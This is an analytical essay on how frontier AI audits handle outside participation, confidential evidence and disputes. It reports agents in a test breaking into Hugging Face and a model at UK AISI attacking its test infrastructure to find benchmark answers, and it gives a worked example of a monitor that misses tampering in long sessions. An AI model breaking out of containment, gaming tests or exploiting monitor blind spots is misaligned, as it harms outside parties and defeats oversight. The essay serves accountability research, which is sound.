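*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent joint test by the same network of government institutes, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). They translated this set, in full or in part, into nine other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the prompts on two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model scored the answers, and people from the participating institutes then scored them again.

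Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. On average, human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Jailbreak protection was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, English answers scored about 8 points below the best-scoring language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

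The automated grader was also less reliable in some languages. It disagreed with human graders on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful material, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. An audit that relied on this grader would therefore tend to overstate how safe the models were.

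The Canadian team used local knowledge to catch a different kind of mistake. It was assessing Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and one prompt asked for help infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would not have been wrong. A translator could have translated the prompt perfectly without noticing this, so letting people with local knowledge review the criteria can make the test more accurate.

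Vij and colleagues call their results indicative. They reported results from one run per language, used few graders, and tested two models that are now far behind the frontier. The exercise is more useful as a guide to running multilingual safety tests than as evidence of how safe current models are.

A later exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the institutes translated the tests from English into eight languages, chosen to include some with plenty of digital text and some with little. Adan and colleagues call Kenya's role in writing tasks "content authority", meaning the power to add tasks or data to someone else's framework. The lead institutes kept "framework authority", which covers the harm categories, the metrics and the automated scoring.

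That scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, and Kenya isn't documented as running any models. Canada had a similar role to Kenya's, so power wasn't simply divided between rich and poor countries. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring, though they don't claim that this division of power caused the errors. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

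Current agents also perform worse outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026), a study from Meta, tested seven agents on a set of tasks translated into ten languages. The share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three attempts was 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English, and larger models did not close the gap. The tasks were machine-translated and experts checked only part of the translation, so some of the gap may come from translation errors. Testing in English may therefore be a sensible way to find the most an agent can do, but the institutes' results show why it isn't enough for testing safeguards.

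### Opening the test to the public

In a public red-teaming exercise, volunteers attack a system to find its flaws. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe an early one from 2021. After users noticed bias in how Twitter cropped photographs, the company released the code at the DEF CON hacking conference and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate harm. This gave those users and others a way to study the problem.

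A much larger exercise took place at DEF CON in August 2023. More than 2,200 people tried to get unwanted outputs from eight language models, in timed sessions with set challenges on subjects from misinformation to security. They produced over 17,000 conversations. Some successful attempts, such as asking a model to play a role, looked much like ordinary use.

Thousands of volunteers at a hacking conference will try things that a small team of specialists wouldn't think of. But they are not a random sample of the public, and they are trying to cause failures, so their success rate is a poor measure of how often a model fails in normal use. The organisers also choose the challenges and judge the results, so volunteers have little say over what the exercise tests. Organisers could change this by having groups outside the industry write some of the challenges.

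### Researchers nobody invited

Independent researchers can test a released model without waiting for its developer to agree on a scope. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) considers audits by researchers and civil society groups vital to oversight in the EU. But developers can cut off their access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who investigated it, without warning or explanation, and that its terms threatened legal action against users whose copyright infringement cost it money.

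Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and proposed two protections. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, follow its rules for reporting flaws and avoid harming users. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it promises not to close their accounts for such research. Longpre and colleagues add that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers beforehand, or an independent reviewer could hear researchers' appeals against account suspensions.

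Their account of how the rules discourage research relies on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. These people had an interest in better protection and had mostly gone ahead with their work, so the account can't show how many others gave up. They argue that a safe harbour wouldn't help criminals, because it protects only people who can later justify their conduct. This argument is convincing for tests of bias or plagiarism but weaker for tests that extract instructions for a weapon, since a later finding of bad faith wouldn't take the instructions back. Advance approval makes more sense for that small group of tests.

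The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, and that Cohere allowed stress testing. Meta and Anthropic limited their protection to research on traditional security flaws and kept the final say on whether researchers had acted in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief that Longpre co-wrote, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. By then more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for it.

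In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published standard terms that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt them agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some of their terms of service for such research, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim against them over authorised work. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* says the terms also cover people who study safety and unexpected behaviour.

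Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but HackerOne's announcement includes no names of developers that have adopted the terms and no promise about keeping accounts open. The terms also apply only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so someone testing a hospital's chatbot built on another company's model might need permission from both the hospital and that company. Voluntary terms also can't protect anyone from prosecution. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that laws protecting security research should explicitly cover work on bias and other harmful outputs.

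### Several evaluators and their disagreements

In the second condition of its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations, each with deep technical expertise, across a range of priority risks. It also asks companies to allow and encourage these organisations to report where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees.

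Evaluators can disagree usefully only if they examine the same question. OpenAI has four evaluators, but their assignments are largely separate, so readers will seldom see two of them do this. At least one important claim in each programme should go to two teams that work separately before comparing results. If they still disagree, they could publish both opinions in one report, as appeal judges do when one dissents. Readers could then see whether the dispute was about the evidence or how much risk is acceptable.

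If evaluators publish their disagreements, a developer can quote whichever opinion is more favorable. Putting both opinions in the same summary would limit this. Publishing a compromise text instead is worse for anyone who has to act on the finding, because it hides how uncertain the finding was.

This condition widens the range of experts involved, though by less if they share funders, and it does little for people who aren't experts. The letter acknowledges part of this problem by describing embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

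### People who never agreed to take part

Testing can harm outsiders. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which was not a participant in the test. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the breach as the first confirmed case of a leading AI company losing control of one of its models in a formal test. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) counts at least four breaches and notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The known data loss was fairly benign, but the owners of the breached systems still had to investigate an attack they had no part in causing.

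Government testers run similar risks. Porcaro reports that in July a model under evaluation at UK AISI tried to break into the institute's own testing infrastructure, looking for answers to an impossible benchmark. The attempt didn't harm anyone outside the institute, but it shows that a public body with no product to sell also needs strong containment.

A human security tester normally gets the owner's permission before attacking a system. An evaluator can't get permission from everyone whose systems an escaped agent might attack, because nobody knows in advance where it will go. A general public interest in safer AI doesn't imply their consent either. So the evaluator has to prevent the harm by testing in an isolated environment, watching the agent continuously and stopping the test if it leaves the agreed targets. If the agent still harms someone, the evaluator owes them prompt notice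 and compensation.

Porcaro would treat advanced AI as American courts treat dynamite. People who carry out such "ultrahazardous" activities are liable for the damage even if they took every reasonable precaution. Victims would no longer have to prove that a laboratory was careless, and developers would have a strong reason to contain their tests. He suggests that the company hosting a model and whoever uses it might each be liable for the full amount. One such claim could ruin a nonprofit evaluator, so evaluators might stop doing the cybersecurity tests that the public most needs. Developers could avoid this by agreeing to cover their evaluators' liability, except where an evaluator broke the containment rules.

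### How much participation does security allow?

Developers and evaluators have good reasons to keep some material from the public. In a paper that UK AISI summarises, Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold test data on weapons and cyberattacks, along with details of successful jailbreaks. How much this restricts participation depends on what people need to see to contribute.

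| Form of participation | What people need to see | Is it compatible with security? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing risks and commenting on scope | A description of the model and the planned subjects | Yes |
| Defining everyday harms, and writing or translating tests for them | Examples of everyday requests and answers | Yes, if the organiser keeps some test questions secret |
| Attacking a released product | The product itself | Yes, with rules on harm and time for the developer to fix flaws |
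| Scoring answers about weapons or cyberattacks | The dangerous answers | Only for a few vetted specialists |
| Open public testing of an unreleased model without safeguards | The model's full abilities | No |
| A public vote on release with all the evidence | Everything the evaluators found | No |

Secrecy is therefore a weak excuse for leaving people out of decisions about an audit's scope, where their absence matters most. Residents near a power station can say that they worry about blackouts, or that they would accept a later release in return for more testing, without reading an attack plan.

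When the evidence has to stay secret, a small panel could see it on the public's behalf. The panel might include technical specialists, a consumer advocate, and someone from the industry at risk, all of whom would be security vetted. They couldn't tell the people they represent what they had read, but they could say whether the public summary was fair and whether the evaluators had dealt with the concerns outsiders raised. The developer shouldn't choose the panel, for the same reason it shouldn't choose its auditor.

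## What does commercial confidentiality do to a fair audit?

An auditor may see all the evidence it needs and still be unable to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outside experts therefore have little evidence to check the figure against.

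### Five kinds of secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods can qualify, and if they leaked, rivals would get for free the research that the developer paid for. Hiding them mainly damages an audit's accuracy, because a second team can't repeat the work without knowing what the first team saw. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a further reason for redacting METR's report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His safety argument is plausible, but it coincides with Anthropic's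 commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it applies to.

Customer data raises a different problem, because the secrets belong to people who never agreed to an audit. Their conversations may contain medical details or a company's unreleased plans. But an auditor who can't read any of them learns less about how the model treats its users, which makes the audit less accurate and less representative. Removing names only partly protects customers, since what they wrote can still identify them.

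Legal privilege keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential so that clients can ask for advice frankly. It covers the communications but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If an engineer discovers a broken safeguard, emailing a lawyer about it doesn't make the fault secret. Companies can make the two hard to separate by running a whole investigation through their lawyers. After its 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One tried to withhold a forensic report as privileged, but a federal court ordered it to hand the report over because the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. An evaluator working under a contract usually can't ask a judge to review such a claim, so the company decides which of its own documents are privileged. This conflicts with the rule that no one should be a judge in their own cause.

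Security-sensitive findings include wording that defeats a safeguard and flaws in a company's defences. Publishing them could help attackers, so the ethicality rule supports secrecy. But secrecy weakens correctability, because other researchers can't repeat an attack that hasn't been published. The secrecy is often temporary, since a developer has much less reason to hide a flaw once it has fixed it.

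Evaluators have secrets too, mainly their test questions. They hide the questions so that developers can't train models on them, but a developer that can't see the questions will struggle to contest its score.

Some material fits more than one category, and companies don't always label it well. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed four of them to protecting intellectual property, but one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought the label should have mentioned operational security as well. These were small mistakes, but only someone who had read the redacted passages could have noticed them.

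### What companies wanted and what they agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

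Anthropic told Reuters the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

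The replies don't contradict much of what the sources described. A company that can remove any confidential passage has considerable control over a report even if it never approves the text. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. However, the account relies on unnamed sources, and negotiators often start with demands they expect to drop. Both companies' published terms are better for evaluators than those the sources described.

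| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of conclusions | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI can't seek a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control, with two restrictions |
| What the company can remove | Passages in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
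| Special restriction | Model architecture is off limits by default | Information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No public results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | That they are excessive, without revealing the contents | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

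Anthropic's terms are the strongest on paper, because a company that fixes its categories beforehand can't easily invent a new one after reading an unwelcome finding. How much this helps depends on how wide the categories are. "Model architecture" is fairly narrow, but a category for anything that might speed up another developer could cover most of the evidence on how quickly AI research is advancing. Clubic reports that Anthropic restricts architectural details because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them.

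METR's heavily redacted November report was written under different terms from these. McCandlish says that work began earlier and was separate from the embedding programme, and the terms for that work let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The report is a warning of how much a company may remove when it has such a broad right, and OpenAI has a similar right over Transluce's findings.

OpenAI's promise not to suppress findings merely because they are unfavourable will be difficult to enforce. Almost any finding about training reveals something about how OpenAI trains its models, so OpenAI will usually be able to cite confidentiality as a reason to remove it. Apollo's right to explain the effect of each redaction gives OpenAI some reason to limit redactions, since a report full of such explanations would look bad.

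Under the attestation rule, an engineer's remark that someone switched a monitor off for a week is only a lead until OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds the logs. That is sound practice when logs exist. But when the only evidence is an employee's memory of a meeting, OpenAI, the company being assessed, decides whether that account counts as evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, readers won't know whether OpenAI was hiding a failure or the employee was wrong.

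Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its contract forbids it to publish those results. Developers' internal models may be more capable than their public ones, so the public could miss the most important findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi gives an example from Anthropic, where adding internal models to the data raised the estimated speedup in progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Transluce's complete findings will at least reach the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee. Its members can ask management about a dangerous internal model, but they can't provide the outside scrutiny that a public report would attract.

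### One finding in three versions

Suppose an auditor tests a developer's claim that its monitoring software catches at least 95 per cent of attempts by AI agents to tamper with the company's code. It could publish its finding in three forms:

- The full version: "We staged 80 attempts and the monitor missed 12. Eleven of the misses were among the 32 attempts we made in very long sessions, because the monitor reads only the end of a long log. Such sessions are 5 per cent of the company's traffic. The claim is false."
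- The redacted version: "We staged a number of attempts. [Passage removed.] The claim is false."
- The redacted version with a statement of effect, which adds: "The company removed our counts, the cause of most misses and its traffic figures. Our conclusion depends on all of them."

Someone reading the full version can calculate that the miss rate was 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 25 per cent, which excludes the 5 per cent the company claimed. She can also find a serious objection. The auditor staged 40 per cent of its attempts in long sessions, which are only 5 per cent of real traffic. Weighting the results to match that traffic gives

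0.05 × 11/32 + 0.95 × 1/48 ≈ 0.037.

On that basis the monitor misses about 3.7 per cent of attempts, and the company's claim may be true. The auditor could reply, with good reason, that an agent trying to avoid detection would choose a long session. The reader has the evidence to decide whether to accept that reply.

A reader of the redacted version learns only the verdict and that the company didn't prevent its publication. She can't tell whether the auditor staged 80 attempts or eight, or whether an engineer could fix the fault in an afternoon.

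From the statement of effect, the reader can see how much she is taking on trust. She can give the conclusion less weight, ask a regulator to look at the missing figures, and notice if the company removes the same kind of evidence every year. But she still can't discover the problem with long sessions, because the auditor hasn't noticed it and so can't disclose it, even in a completely honest statement.

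METR's November report resembles the third version. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Zvi, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts might have combined it differently, so more readers would have helped most with this evidence.

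### Summaries and silent omissions

A company's summary of its confidential evidence can be true and still mislead readers. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

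The difference matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to judge whether it has reached a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR could make the comparison because it had read both versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have redacted the private figures from METR's review, and it was fair to leave them in.

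METR has also judged whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. In an October 2025 review of a sabotage report, METR (2025) found them justified on balance and accurately marked. In its Opus 4.6 review, it considered each redaction's scope and stated reason, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. It concluded that publishing the five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much about the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. These redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions, unlike those in November.

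A marked redaction at least shows readers that something is missing. Anthropic also gave METR information about Opus 4.6 in private correspondence that it left out of its report, and METR did not review whether the report should have included it. Some of this information helped Anthropic, because METR withdrew an objection after receiving a private explanation. METR had objected that the company hadn't explained why the model refused fewer safety research tasks than its predecessors. Readers know that an explanation exists, but not what it was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns a report for which Anthropic requested no specific redactions, yet METR again used non-public evidence and had to point out where.

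### When the auditor keeps the secrets

When test questions are secret, the developer has to trust the evaluator, which reverses their usual positions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* describes SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are meant to be impossible to find online.

The test's difficulty also makes it hard to contest. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialisms. The score may be low because the questions require rare practical knowledge, as SecureBio intends, or because some of the official answers are debatable. A developer would need to see particular questions to argue that their answers are debatable. Epoch AI notes that outsiders can usually analyse example questions from such benchmarks. These examples show the style of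 a test but won't reveal a mistake in the hidden questions.

A few bad questions can decide a close result. Suppose a regulator restricts any model that scores above 50 per cent on a secret 200-question test, and a model gets 102 right, or 51 per cent. If ten of the questions are so badly worded that a guess earns credit, and the model got credit for eight of them, it scored 94 out of 190 on the rest, or 49.5 per cent. The developer sees only the 51 per cent and can't find the error. If a model narrowly passes because of bad questions, the public can't find the error either.

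An evaluator can give up some secrecy without ruining the test. It can show disputed questions to a neutral expert, or to the developer if it then replaces them. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the questions before testing. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the code. A reviewer who later receives the file can check it against the hash to confirm that nobody altered the questions after seeing the model's answers. Hashing is easy and works today, but it doesn't show that the questions were any good.

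### The AI Act's duty of confidentiality

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets, source code, national security and the effectiveness of inspections and audits. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

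The Act therefore deals with secrecy mainly by restricting the people who receive a secret. A developer facing an Article 92 evaluation can't withhold material simply because it is commercially sensitive. The protection for trade secrets also has exceptions under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, including one for revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Officials can still exchange information and issue warnings.

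Article 78 gives the public no right to see the evidence and doesn't specify how much an official summary must contain. The duty to delete data could also make a finding harder to correct if an authority deleted the data too early. A regulator should keep the evidence at least until the deadline for challenging its finding has passed.

The Code of Practice asks developers that sign it to send outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A developer's contract with its evaluator could therefore keep a report from the Office, unless the Office used its powers to demand the information.

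### Remedies from courts and computing

Courts have long had to decide cases that depend on confidential information. In commercial disputes, English judges can set up a confidentiality ring, which limits sensitive documents to named lawyers and experts. A ring would help a developer that suspects an evaluator of putting more effort into testing its model than a rival's. The developer's expert could compare the records of both tests without telling the developer's engineers how the rival's model works.

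In 2016, a federal judge in New York gave a defence expert this sort of access to the source code of software that the city's crime laboratory used to interpret mixed DNA samples. He found that the program dropped some data from its calculations, a step the laboratory had not disclosed. The laboratory disputed that this mattered, but the defence had not been able to raise the question before its expert saw the code.

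In British national security cases, some people face evidence they aren't allowed to see. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, reads it and argues for them, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. In 2009, the House of Lords ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* that people under control orders, which restricted their movements, must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. By analogy, a developer that fails a secret test should at least learn which skills it covered and what kinds of answers counted against the model. If an advocate read confidential audit evidence for the public, she would have no single client to instruct her, so she would need questions from outside experts before she read it.

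A court can appoint a neutral expert, even one neither side would have picked, to read confidential material and report to both sides. METR played roughly this role when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's report, but Anthropic chose METR. Evaluators also need internal limits on who can see confidential information before companies will trust them. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restrictive, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Clubic reports that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic, but it means fewer colleagues can catch the team's mistakes.

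Layered reports give each audience as much as it can safely have. The public might get the conclusions and main figures, the board would also get the evidence, and a regulator would get everything, including what management told the board. The regulator's layer is important because a board has its own reasons to keep a damaging finding quiet.

Some computing techniques let a developer and an evaluator run a test without reading each other's secrets. One is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads its model, the evaluator loads its questions, and only the agreed results come out. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time.

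A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. A developer could keep a model's weights secret and still prove that the model produced a particular answer. In 2024, Haochen Sun and co-authors reported proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving 300 runs one after another would take about three days, and frontier models are much larger.

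| Remedy | Who sees the secret | Record on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality ring | Named lawyers and experts for each side | No known use in a dispute over an audit |
| Security-cleared advocate | A vetted lawyer for the excluded side | No known use |
| Neutral expert | Someone who reports to both sides | METR has exposed a gap between private and public reports, though the developer chose it |
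| Layered reports | The board and regulator see more than the public | METR has written private reports to companies before a public one, and Transluce's report to a board committee is still to come |
| Secure enclave | Neither side sees the other's material | In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and UK AISI used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as a stand-in |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody but the owner | Shown on much smaller models |

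Both technical tools suit fixed tests with clear scores. They would have helped little with METR's November report, where the difficulty was interpreting ambiguous evidence, some of it from interviews with staff. The legal remedies work better when an audit requires judgment, but they depend on a court or regulator that can punish leaks and order disclosure. A voluntary contract can set up a confidentiality ring or appoint a neutral expert, but it can't easily reproduce those powers.

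### What better terms could restore

In the invented finding, the developer needed to protect only how its monitor reads long logs. It could have withheld the cause of the misses and still let the auditor publish the number of attempts, the number of misses and the share of long sessions. Readers could then have done the calculation that cast doubt on the verdict. A good redaction rule would require companies to remove as little as possible and, where possible, to give a range such as "10 to 20 per cent" instead of a blank.

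Redactions could also expire. A company could release details of a flaw after fixing it, and a ban on publishing results about an internal model could end when the company releases the model or after six months, whichever comes first. An attestation rule could set a deadline of, say, ten working days, after which the evaluator may publish the employee's account as unconfirmed.

Companies shouldn't be able to disclose only the confidential information that helps them. Under current terms, a developer could publish the one redacted figure that supports its case and keep the rest hidden. American courts limit a similar tactic with privileged legal advice. A party that deliberately reveals part of that advice in a federal case may have to reveal more on the same subject if fairness requires considering the two together. An audit contract could similarly give the evaluator the right to respond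 with the related evidence.

Better contract terms can't help much when the evidence itself must stay confidential. If Anthropic is right that a full account of its speedup would help others go faster, no contract with METR could let the public check that account safely. Anthropic could let a second evaluator and a government institute read it separately, which would make an undetected mistake less likely, but everyone else would still have to trust reviewers chosen by the company or the state.

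## Can a wrong finding be challenged and corrected?

When the evidence behind a finding is secret, few people can notice a mistake in it, and anyone who does needs somewhere to report it, as Leventhal's correctability rule requires. Developers of frontier models often get a chance to object before an evaluator publishes. After publication, almost nobody has a right to appeal the finding to someone other than the evaluator, unless a government has acted on it.

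### Five remedies

In the power-grid case, the firm counted six harmful answers out of 300 and the developer disputed four of them. There are five ways the dispute could go from there:

- In a factual check, the developer reads the draft and points out errors, such as a test run on the wrong version of a filter. The firm decides what to change.
- In a printed reply, the developer gives its own view alongside the report. The finding stays the same, but readers see the objection.
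- In a re-test, the firm or another team collects new evidence.
- In an appeal, someone who didn't carry out the audit rules on the dispute. An appeal could settle whether a textbook answer counts as help, which no amount of extra testing would.
- In a public correction, the firm changes a published finding and tells the people who relied on it.

A factual check takes little effort, and evaluators need one, especially if they rely on AI agents for analysis. Mother Jones also reports that the analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation made mistakes. A developer's engineers are well placed to catch such mistakes, but they have little reason to report one that makes their model look safer, so a factual check will remove more false alarms than false reassurances.

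Re-tests are lopsided in the same way, because only a developer that fails will ask for one. Suppose the firm accepts safeguards that fail on at most 3 of 300 requests. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 2 per cent, twice what the developer claims, would pass about 15 per cent of the time. If a developer that fails can demand a second test, and the second result replaces the first, the chance of passing rises to more than a quarter, even though the safeguards are no better. If the firm instead combines the two tests and allows six failures in 600 requests, the overall chance of passing is only about 16 per cent. If the developer has repaired the safeguards between tests, the report should give both results separately, because the second test measures a different product.

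A fair re-test also depends on good records. OpenAI argued in May 2026 that evaluation reports should state which claim the test set-up was meant to support. Otherwise, a developer could respond to a finding about a model's abilities by re-testing it with the safety filters on. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, already recommends the records a second team would need, but its steps end with debugging the evaluation, and none covers complaints.

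### When a reply becomes pressure

The power-grid developer might send back 40 comments on the draft. Some would correct real errors, but others would ask the firm to replace "failed" with "showed mixed results" or to move an unfavorable number to an appendix. The firm may agree because each request is small, the release date is close, and it wants to be invited back. By the fourth round of comments, the developer may have changed the conclusion without having formal control over it.

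The Hugging Face investigators admitted that a similar concern had affected their report, and British public inquiries have long experience with the problem. Inquiries usually show people any criticism of them before publishing it, a practice called Maxwellisation after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who sued over a critical government report in the 1970s. In 1974 the Court of Appeal held that the inspectors had treated him fairly even though they had not shown him their tentative conclusions, but inquiries kept up the practice. It can delay a report considerably. The Iraq Inquiry finished its public hearings in 2011 but did not report until 2016, partly because of replies from people it criticised. In 2015 the families of soldiers killed in Iraq threatened to sue because the chairman would not set a deadline.

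A limit fixed in the contract, say ten working days and one round of comments, would prevent most of this. It should be separate from the time a developer gets to repair a flaw. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants time to fix flaws before the findings are published. That is reasonable for the details of an attack that still works, but the evaluator can usually publish its verdict at once and hold back only those details.

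Evaluators can also log every change they make after the developer sees the draft. An entry in the power-grid log might read: "Draft: six answers gave real help. Objection: four contain only textbook material. Final: two gave real help and four repeated a textbook. Reason: our definition of real help, written before testing, excludes textbook material." Readers can then see that the evaluators accepted the developer's objection and judge whether they should have. The log would also show if the definition had been written after the objection.

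Publishing the developer's reply separately, under its own name, lets the developer reject the finding in its own words, so the evaluator has much less need to negotiate the wording with it. None of these safeguards catches an evaluator that softens its first draft because it expects a dispute. A second team that scores the same answers without seeing the first team's report has a better chance of exposing that.

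### OpenAI's dispute procedure

OpenAI lists dispute resolution among its protocols for embedded assessments, and Transluce has published the process for its pilot. Disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then escalate them to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't resolve them, Transluce can raise its concerns with the Committee directly.

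According to OpenAI (2025), the Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. A Transluce researcher who thinks a manager is hiding something can therefore reach people with the power to act on it, which few outside evaluators could do before.

Even so, this is an appeal to the company under assessment. The Committee may be independent of OpenAI's managers, but its members owe their duties to OpenAI's foundation. Transluce's published terms set no deadline for a decision. In a six-week pilot, an access dispute that took three weeks to settle would use up half the time on site.

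The procedure is also designed for the evaluator's complaints about its working conditions. OpenAI can read Transluce's report in advance and ask for redactions, but the published terms don't let it refer a conclusion it thinks is wrong to a neutral expert. This gap matters less for OpenAI than it would for a smaller developer, because OpenAI can easily publish a rebuttal that far more people will read than the report.

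Apollo's agreement relies more on publicity, since Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits of its work. According to the terms Zvi quotes, Apollo also plans two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on evaluations, internal use and the detectability of subversion. If someone finds a mistake in the first report, Apollo could correct it in the second, when its staff may still have access to the evidence.

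### Rights under the EU AI Act

European law gives developers the strongest procedural rights. Article 94 of the AI Act applies Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission must state the exact grounds for any measure, notify the provider without delay, and explain the available remedies and their deadlines. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to be heard before it acts. In an emergency, the Commission may act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

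If the Commission plans to fine a provider, Article 101 also requires it to send the provider its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider normally has two months to ask the EU courts to annul any other binding decision, which stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

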